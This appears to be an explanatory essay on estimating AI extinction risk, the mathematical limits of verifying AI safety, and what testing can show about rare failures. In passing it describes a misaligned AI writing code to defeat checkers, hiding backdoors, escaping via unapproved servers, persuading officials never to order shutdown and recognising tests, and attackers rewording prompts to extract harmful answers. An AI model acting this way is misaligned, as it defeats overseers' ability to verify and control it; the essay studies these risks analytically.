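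The Palisade interviews are far more selective. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. It acknowledges that safety staff were over-represented. Safety staff may know more about the dangers than other researchers, but many chose the job because they were already worried. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

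The audience at a talk can hold even more extreme views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about his book at Harvard in March 2026. They asked the general AI Impacts question but told respondents to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range beforehand and in the 60–80% range after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions.

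Only 35 of the 89 audience members changed their answers, 29 of them upwards, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved a whole range because enough people near the middle crossed a boundary, much as the AI Impacts median moved from 5% to 10%. Newcomers changed their answers most, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. An estimate that one friendly event can shift this much is a poor guide to the size of the risk, although Kestin and Soares are studying opinions and don't present it as one.

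### How the form of the question changes the answer

The Harvard audience had to choose one of seven ranges. The lowest, "Under 5%", did not distinguish a 4% chance from one in a million. The middle one was labeled "roughly a coin flip", and someone who had no idea might well have chosen it. The AI Impacts respondents could write any number, so the different formats may explain part of the difference between a median of 5% and one near 50%.

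Another format had the opposite effect. In an experiment by the organizers of the 2022 tournament, respondents read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that it isn't clear the lower answers are more accurate. She adds that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. If considering unlikely events more carefully always led people to answers near one in a million, those researchers should give lower numbers. Even so, such a large effect from a change of format is a strong reason not to rely on the exact figure.

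AI Impacts finds similar effects on less emotional subjects. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date 56 years later, 2098, even though the two questions sound nearly the same.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Their survey, from the summer of 2024, used an open question to ask respondents what single thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

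This corrects the impression that AI researchers spend most of their time worrying about extinction, but it doesn't show that they think catastrophe is very unlikely. A researcher could believe there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI later this century and still be more worried about fake videos at the next election. The criticism that probabilities hide disagreement applies to a headline median, but AI Impacts also publishes the individual answers, which differ enormously. O'Donovan's team also had low participation. They invited 99,516 people and kept 4,260 responses, about 4%. The 7.6% response rate they report includes everyone who started the survey.

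### Agreement among language models

The estimates Kauk obtained from 241 language models varied much less than those AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

This agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the 241 models learned from much of the same text, including the published surveys. Of their explanations, 18% mention surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk himself considers it unlikely that the answers are independent judgments.

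He did find that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. If price reflects ability, the higher estimates might reflect a better understanding of what AI can do. But more capable models might also have memorized more of what people have written about it, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones.

Human forecasters also influence one another, though less uniformly. Hinton called 10% reasonable the same week that Hubinger's 10% was widely reported, so the two statements should not count as separate measurements.

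### No track record and no agreed comparison

A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain makes hundreds of such forecasts, and anyone can count how often it rains. Nobody can do this for human extinction. Survival reveals very little about which forecaster was right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that one says extinction has a 10% chance in the next decade and another says 0.1%, and that at first both seem equally credible. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the probability that the first forecaster was right falls only from 50% to

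0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

Forecasts about AI progress have had more chances to fail. In 2016, researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, and by the end of 2024 they expected it by 2042. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. People who underestimated the speed of progress may also have underestimated the danger, but predicting mathematical ability well would not show that someone could predict whether AI would kill people. Forecasts of smaller disasters would be a closer test. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come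 by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, and outsiders will be able to check whether such an event has happened by then.

Forecasters without a track record can look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to suggest how often something happens. An insurer, for example, prices a new driver's cover based on how often other new drivers have accidents. For advanced AI, the estimate depends largely on which class the forecaster chooses.

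One possible reference class is new technologies that people feared would end humanity, none of which has. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in *n* cases is 1/(*n* + 2). This gives about 8% with 10 earlier technologies and about 1% with 100, so the estimate depends on which technologies are counted. Any such list will also show no extinctions, however high the risk was, because people can compile one only if humanity has survived.

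Someone else might compare AI with the arrival of a more capable species. Humans drove many large animals to extinction, but rats, pigeons and especially dogs did well among them. A third comparison is the conquest of weaker societies by stronger ones, after which the conquered people usually survived under foreign rule. This suggests disempowerment more than extinction, although conquerors generally wanted workers and taxpayers, which an AI might not need. Each comparison matches advanced AI in one respect but differs in another that could decide the outcome, and no past case involved a new kind of agent more capable than humans at nearly everything.

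### What rough estimates are good for

Grace agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable. Her first reason for defending them is that people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Even crude guesses are enough to show that it's false. The data can also support a remark she made to New Scientist. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes her as saying that belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage.

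She also argues that a government can't avoid guessing. If it lets companies build more powerful systems, it is betting that the benefits outweigh the danger, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. A written guess at least lets other people find the step they disagree with. Christiano gave separate numbers for takeover (22%) and deaths (11%), so a critic can accept the first and reject the second. Similarly, the tournament showed that experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about how often one would end in extinction.

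This defence works for large differences. Someone who puts extinction at 0.4% by 2100 and someone who puts it at 50% really disagree, and it is worth finding out why. A difference between 5% and 10% doesn't establish a real disagreement, because a change in wording can move a group's median from one to the other.

Probability estimates also don't determine what anyone should do. Portfolio reports that 34% of the researchers in the 2024 survey were most optimistic about faster AI development over the next five years, 34% were most optimistic about slower development, and 29% preferred the current speed. Since 51% had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, at least one researcher in six apparently saw a risk of that size and still did not prefer to slow down.

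## What can be proved mathematically about an AI system's safety

A probability of catastrophe covers many possible AI systems, most of which don't exist yet. A developer about to release one system has to answer the narrower question of whether that system is safe. A complete safety claim specifies the system, the property it should have, the environment in which people will use it, the period covered, and the level of confidence. The table gives two invented examples.

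| Part of the claim | Warehouse robot | Advanced AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | One robot with one version of its software | One model with its tools, its memory and any later updates |
| Property | Never touches a person while moving faster than 1 metre per second | Does not disempower humans |
| Environment | A flat, dry floor where people walk no faster than 2 metres per second | Anywhere people use it |
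| Period | One year | As long as any copy runs |
| Confidence | At most a one-in-a-million chance of a violation | Not yet decided |

A change to any part can make the claim false. The robot could be safe on a dry floor but skid into somebody on a wet one. The assistant's developer has a more basic problem, because nobody has precisely defined a violation.

Developers can support a safety claim with proof, testing or argument. A proof covers every case that satisfies its stated assumptions, including cases nobody thought of. Testing covers only the cases somebody tries, and drawing conclusions about other cases requires further assumptions. An argument combines proofs, test results and expert judgment. Even a proof needs an argument to explain why its assumptions hold where the system is used.

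*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Such failures are a reason to want proofs. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers calculate the loads and add a margin, but they don't prove that a bridge will never fall.

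**Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies a **specification**, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Some researchers take a well-known limit of formal verification as proof that nobody can ever show advanced AI to be safe.

### Why no method works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code. The second program would then run forever if the predictor predicts that it will stop, and stop if the predictor predicts that it will run forever, so the predictor would be wrong either way. Computer scientists call this prediction task the halting problem.

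Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the result to safety. Take any computation that can't hurt anyone by itself, and build a program with two steps:

1. Run the computation until it finishes.
2. Do something that harms people.

For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. A checker that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones could therefore tell whether any given computation finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker can exist.

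Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program only a few lines long. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they haven't proved the conjecture. Nobody can currently prove that the program will leave the safe closed, because that would also prove the conjecture.

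Violations are easier to establish than safety. An observer who runs the program and sees it open the safe has conclusive evidence of a violation. If the safe is still closed after a billion steps, the program may open it on the next one. Pérez-Acle shows that for some other requirements, no general method can confirm every violation either. One example is the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer, because a customer who has waited a year may still get one tomorrow. If the requirement is instead to answer within ten seconds, an observer can tell when the program has failed. A developer who wants an AI system to obey a shutdown command should therefore specify how quickly it must do so.

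Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program will ever print the letter X, or whether it will ever harm a person. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length, which anyone can measure directly.

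### Proofs about particular programs

Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about a particular program. If the harmless computation in the two-step example is counting to ten, it clearly finishes, so the program is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition of the halting problem.

A much larger example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can do with a computer's memory and devices. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification in every case. The work took about 20 person-years, even though they had kept the kernel small and designed it with the proof in mind. The original proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that some short pieces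 of low-level code contained no mistakes, so a faulty chip could still make the kernel fail. The specification also covers only the kernel's own behaviour, so the proof doesn't rule out the kernel running a harmful program, such as one that designs a weapon.

Verification can also be automatic if users accept that the verifier will reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical check for harm must have some error rate, however small, but a verifier can be designed so that its only errors are rejections of harmless programs.

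A safety rule can reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this by applying the crudest available rule, which admits a system only if it contains no forbidden operation, to every possible system of a very simple kind. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would have admitted more, because an exact check is possible for systems this small.

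Another option is to build systems from parts that are easy to verify. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary neural network as its main example. The network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. In principle someone could test every input, but an input of 100 characters at 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴¹. Melo and colleagues suggest an arrangement that needs less computation, in which a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This guarantees that every final output passes the judge, though they concede that writing the judge is the hard part.

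Alfonseca and colleagues expected this objection. They argue that verifiable systems are too restricted to help with epidemics or poverty, and that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world. However, a system that can run any program can still be limited in the actions it can take. A program with no instruction for opening the safe will never open it, whatever else it calculates. An AI assistant is harder to limit this way because it produces text, which people then act on, and no single instruction corresponds to harm.

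### Hard cases that somebody has to build

Pérez-Acle also examined how often a checker fails on ordinary programs. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none among programs of any length.

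He then wrote programs designed to defeat particular checkers. Each program had a time limit, ran the checker on its own code, and did the opposite of the checker's verdict. Of eight checkers, only the one that ran the program for its full time limit was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong about the program designed to defeat it at every time limit he tried. A time limit therefore makes a perfect check possible, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program.

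This matters for AI because a misaligned system that wrote code for itself or for others could deliberately choose a hard case. A human attacker could do something similar, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If a system has no reason to hide anything, hard cases should be rare, as they were among the random programs. The sensible response to code that nobody can verify is to refuse to run it, which works as long as the people in charge can do without it.

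### Recent impossibility claims

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim results that go beyond Rice's theorem. Some are unreviewed preprints, including Pérez-Acle's and the four discussed after it.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the process by which an AI system modifies itself. He assumes that a general AI can run any program and change itself without a fixed limit. He proves that no algorithm can always tell, from a certificate that the present version is safe, whether the next version will be safe. He accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment.

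For a developer, this means that a proof about version 5 doesn't carry over to version 6, though the developer may still be able to prove things about version 6. A system could reject every change that comes without a proof, but it would then miss some safe improvements, just as a cautious verifier rejects some safe programs. Gumbau Mezquita treats arrangements of this kind as giving up generality, speed or exactness, and concludes that only narrow AI can have lasting certified safety. That conclusion depends mostly on his definition of general AI, which requires open-ended self-modification. People willing to accept a system that improved itself only in ways it could justify might not lose much.

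Such a gate is the subject of Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. He compares two ways of deciding whether a system may adopt a change to itself. A classifier looks at some features of the change and predicts whether it is safe, while a verifier accepts it only with a proof. If safe and unsafe changes can look alike to the classifier, then

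chance of accepting a safe change ≤ C × (chance of accepting an unsafe change)^β,

where C and β depend on how much the two kinds overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. As the developer tightens the classifier to keep the total risk bounded, it accepts fewer and fewer safe changes as well. In one of his examples the chances of accepting an unsafe change add up to no more than 1 over a million proposals. The best classifier would then accept at most about 87 out of a million safe changes, against about 500,000 for a verifier.

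Scrivens notes an exception. If the permitted risk falls slowly enough from one change to the next, a classifier could in theory keep the total risk bounded and still accept improvements indefinitely, although at a far lower rate than a verifier. His result is a good argument for using proofs where they are available, but the comparison assumes a verifier that accepts about half of the safe changes, and nobody has one for a property like "does not disempower humans".

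In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to prove five kinds of impossibility. One theorem concerns how rare safe behaviour is. A system that answers yes or no to each of 16 inputs can behave in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. Yao assumes that exactly one of these is safe, so only one in 65,536 systems is safe, and this fraction halves with each additional input.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption. If safety instead required a "no" to one dangerous request and allowed any answer to the other 15, half of all the systems would be safe. With three dangerous requests, one in eight would be. Developers also train systems rather than choosing them at random, so the share of safe systems among all conceivable ones is weak evidence of what training will produce.

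In another theorem, Yao states that safe networks occupy no volume among possible networks, so a search would essentially never find one. His proof sketch relies on a small change always being able to make a safe network unsafe, which is true of networks on the boundary between safe and unsafe but not of networks that are safe by some margin. When he sampled 50,000 random policies, he found about 186 that met his threshold for low hazard, though that standard is looser than the one in the theorem.

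Yao's result about the difficulty of checking is better supported. He shows that verifying perfect safety belongs to a class of problems for which no fast general method is known, and probably none exists. Like Turing's, this result concerns the worst case, and verifiers often solve particular problems of that class quickly. Yao replies that an intelligent and misaligned system would look for the worst case. He has a point, but his reply assumes that such a system is already running, and a developer could refuse to deploy a system without a safety proof.

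*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims more than its theorem proves. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a long random string has high complexity. Hasan proves that a fixed formal system can't prove the combined statement that an AI's output follows the rules and that the record of it has a complexity above a certain level. He concludes that some outputs follow the rules but can never be certified. But the combined statement may be unprovable only because of the part about complexity. Suppose the rule is that an output must start with a zero. A zero followed by a million random digits follows the rule, and anyone can confirm this by reading the first digit, even though no one can prove how complex the string is.

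The peer-reviewed paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims, based on the halting problem and related results, that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general AI. The halting problem alone would not establish that. Even if no procedure can decide which general systems are aligned, some of them may be, just as Goldbach's program may be perfectly safe although nobody can prove it yet.

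### The size of neural networks

The theorems don't rule out proofs about particular systems, but the systems people most want to verify are large neural networks. Programmers write each line of ordinary code for a purpose, and that structure helps people verify it, whereas training a neural network produces a long list of numbers, few of which have a purpose that anyone can state.

Many networks contain units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two modes, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a verifier presented in 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size by ruling out large groups of combinations together. Later verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but mostly for narrow questions, such as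 whether a tiny change to one picture can change its label. The largest language models have many billions of parameters, and the questions about them are much broader.

Scrivens's experiment gives an idea of the distance. He used GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and allowed changes only through an add-on with 147,456 of them. His verifier accepted any change that stayed within a certain distance of a starting point already known to be safe. It calculated the distance as

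radius = safety margin / sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the most that behaviour can change for a given change in the parameters. With a margin of 6 and a sensitivity of 3, for example, any change up to a distance of 2 is safe. The verifier accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but this guarantee depends on estimates of the sensitivity. If the true value in the example were 6, changes beyond a distance of 1 could be unsafe and the verifier would still accept them. Without relying on estimates, Scrivens could give the guarantee only for systems of up to 17,408 parameters. The method also requires somebody to establish beforehand that the starting point is safe, and by how much.

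Developers could extract what a network has learned, turn it into ordinary code, and have a verifier check that code instead of the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research on this approach. It won't work for everything a network can do. Similarly, a physicist can usually write a program for a way she has discovered to steer a rocket, but she can't write down how she recognizes her mother's face.

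### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader way around the size problem. Their group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
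- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

In one version, the AI proposes a plan, and the verifier uses the world model to check the plan's consequences before anyone carries it out. The proof is about the plan, so the network that produced the plan doesn't have to be small or readable. The size of neural networks is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears.

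Besides a complete proof, Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that gets closer to the truth as the computer does more work. Such an estimate is a much weaker basis for deciding whether to deploy a system, because we can know that it will eventually be right and still know little about how wrong it is today. The researchers hope that AI will make proofs easier to find. A simple program can check a finished proof line by line, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. But faster proof-finding would not help much with the other two components.

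### Specifying harm and disempowerment

Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications for AI from none at all, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete statement of what humans want in every context. Each step up would provide more safety if someone could achieve it, but nobody is close to writing the complete statement.

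One example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification needs a detailed model of the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then a verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and a mathematical definition has to classify each one as harmful or not.

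The requirement that a system not disempower humans is harder still. Developers could replace it with requirements that a verifier can check, such as that the system never copies itself to an unapproved server and always shuts down within ten seconds of a command. These would block some routes to a takeover, but a system could meet them and still persuade officials never to give the shutdown command.

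They would also do little about gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if every AI system does what its owner wants. No single system would then show a violation, so the specification would have to cover all of them together, along with the economy and the governments that use them. It could require that people remain able to take back the power they have delegated, but historians and political scientists could reasonably disagree about whether they still can, even with all the facts.

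### Modelling the world

A proof about a plan is only as good as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a plan has *n* steps. If the verifier has proved the plan safe in the model, the chance that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a 100-step plan has at least a 90% chance of being safe, but for a 1,000-step plan the guarantee falls to 37%. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of safety over a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. The true chance of safety might be much higher than the guarantee, since many errors in a model do no harm. But the errors may also be worse than usual, because a planner that searches for the best plan the verifier will accept may favour plans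 for which the model is too optimistic.

The most ambitious world models would follow from the laws of physics. Computing them would take enormous effort, and they would also need measured facts, such as the facts about human cells that determine whether a molecule is poisonous. Less ambitious versions range from models that human experts have checked to trained simulators that nobody can inspect. A single system could combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of society.

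People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe in every case. This works for the warehouse robot, which has to stop in time whichever way a person walks, but it works badly for an assistant that sends messages. If the model allows that a reader might do anything after reading a message, then every message could lead to disaster and the verifier will reject them all. Limiting the model to reasonable reactions avoids this, but the proof then depends on a forecast of what people find persuasive, and a highly capable AI might be better at that than whoever wrote the model.

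Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough for a safety proof. They argue that an AI able to seize power would need to predict the results of complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to predict at all, but it doesn't show that people could build a model good enough for a proof. The AI would need accurate predictions about only one plan that works, whereas a verifier's model must be accurate about every plan the verifier approves. The AI's predictions might also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

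They also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that in a world model those beliefs are at least written down. A written assumption is easier to criticize than one nobody noticed, but critics would still have to find the wrong assumption before the system acted on it.

Later work has developed the programme without removing these difficulties. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simplified description that a verifier can use. It cites earlier results in which researchers could measure the error introduced by the simplification, but the proposal is still a research vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't make a system safe, because errors can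 also enter through observation, memory, planning, execution or later updates. The warehouse robot could have a perfect model of how people walk and still hit someone its camera had missed.

For now, guarantees are most realistic for parts of a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules and still reduce how much people have to control directly. For example, a developer might verify the software that limits which servers a model can reach, but not the model itself. This proof would remove one way for a misaligned system to escape, provided that the hardware worked and no employee gave the system another way out.

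## What testing can show about rare failures

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, a developer can run it many times and count the failures. This reveals little about rare failures, even if each test input is a random draw from the inputs people will later send, as we assume for now. Distribution shift, or a model that recognizes tests, can make this assumption false.

### The rule of three

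Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

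p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate (3 divided by 300). *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what the 95% means: if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which would also require a belief about the rate before the test.

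A million clean trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million, which allows up to 3,000 expected failures in a billion uses. Lowering that to one expected failure requires a bound of one in a billion, which takes about three billion clean trials. Even at a true rate of one in a billion, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a billion uses. Language models can reach a billion uses quickly, because people query them billions of times every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

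Public safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. If a model passes all 520 prompts in a set, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%. Passing all 2,100 prompts in the largest set the paper reviews lowers that limit to 0.14%. A model that failed on one prompt in a thousand would have a 73% chance of passing every prompt in a set of 313.

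### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called a prior, and updates it after the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If *m* equals *n*, the result is about one half. A million clean trials therefore justify only even odds on another million, and the chance of a clean billion is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of a clean billion, the developer would need about 19 billion clean trials.

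With *m* = 1, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2), the same rule that gave different answers for feared technologies. The uniform prior poorly describes what most developers believe, since it gives a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time. Someone who knows more about the system can start with a better prior, but then has to justify it.

### What aircraft software showed

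Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the even-odds result for running time instead of trials in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000.

The target for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This was reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But an observer with no prior evidence would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would last another billion.

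Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

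Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem either. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing would reveal. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failure has the same difficulty.

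Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a trial takes seconds and thousands can run at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that fast testing could be practical for some systems that receive inputs slowly. If a program received one input a month in use and testers could check one every tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their own paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that doubts about the test equipment and about whatever decides which answers are correct then become the main limit on confidence.

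This limit is severe for AI. Nobody can read three billion replies, so another model has to grade them. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a million, people would have 3,000 false alarms to investigate. If it never detected a certain kind of harm, the developer could run any number of trials without finding it.

### How far evidence about the design can help

The usual reply is that testers rarely start from ignorance, because they know who built the system, how simple it is and how similar products have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use such knowledge without claiming too much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how an assessor states a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and the calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief. *Safety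 Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high confidence before testing could reduce the road testing a self-driving car needs to a feasible amount.

An invented example shows why the assessor has to assume the least favourable prior. A developer is 90% sure that a system has no faults, and the system then passes a million tests. If a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 uses, it would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so the developer can be nearly sure that the system is faultless. But if a faulty version would fail once in 100 million uses, it would pass all the tests 99% of the time, so the developer's confidence stays at about 90%, and nearly all of it comes from the evidence about the design.

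Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer can then give it an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they had put that chance at 46% before the test.

Such a belief needs good evidence, and a record of past successes provides less than people expect. By the 1/(n + 2) rule, ten successful products from the same process still leave about an 8% chance that the next one misses its target. Even this estimate assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. The assumption is doubtful for AI models because each generation differs from the last in size, training and abilities.

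A proof, like the one for the seL4 kernel, can support a belief that a small program has no faults. That is the most helpful kind of prior belief to have when interpreting test results, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody should hold it about driving software based on machine learning.

Developers can also gather evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method in which a small release that runs without failures justifies a larger one. The method makes sense when a failure in the small release would be tolerable.

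### Why AI systems make the problem harder

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but copies of one model share their weaknesses. Suppose an assistant relies on a search engine, and on one day in a thousand the search results make every copy misbehave at once. A million trials on a single day would amount to one trial for this failure, with a 99.9% chance of missing it. To bound its rate at one day in a thousand, the developer would need to test on about 3,000 different days.

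Different systems, like safeguards, can fail together. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The combination was more reliable than one version, but much less reliable than it would have been if the versions had failed independently. Inputs that made one team's version fail tended to be hard for the others too.

Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more effective. The model Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for one of its 25 rewordings. Someone who tried all the rewordings would soon find that one, however rarely ordinary users typed it. An attacker can also repeat a question. If each attempt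 has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Testers have no observed frequency for AI seizing power. Ordinary conversations don't test whether a model would do so, because they give it no opportunity, and a developer can't safely create a million real opportunities. Even after a billion harmless conversations, *n* is still zero for this question. The formula 1/(n + 2) then gives 50%, which is what the uniform prior gives without any evidence. Testers have to study simulations or milder behaviour instead, and they need a separate argument to connect the results to an actual seizure of power.

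### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

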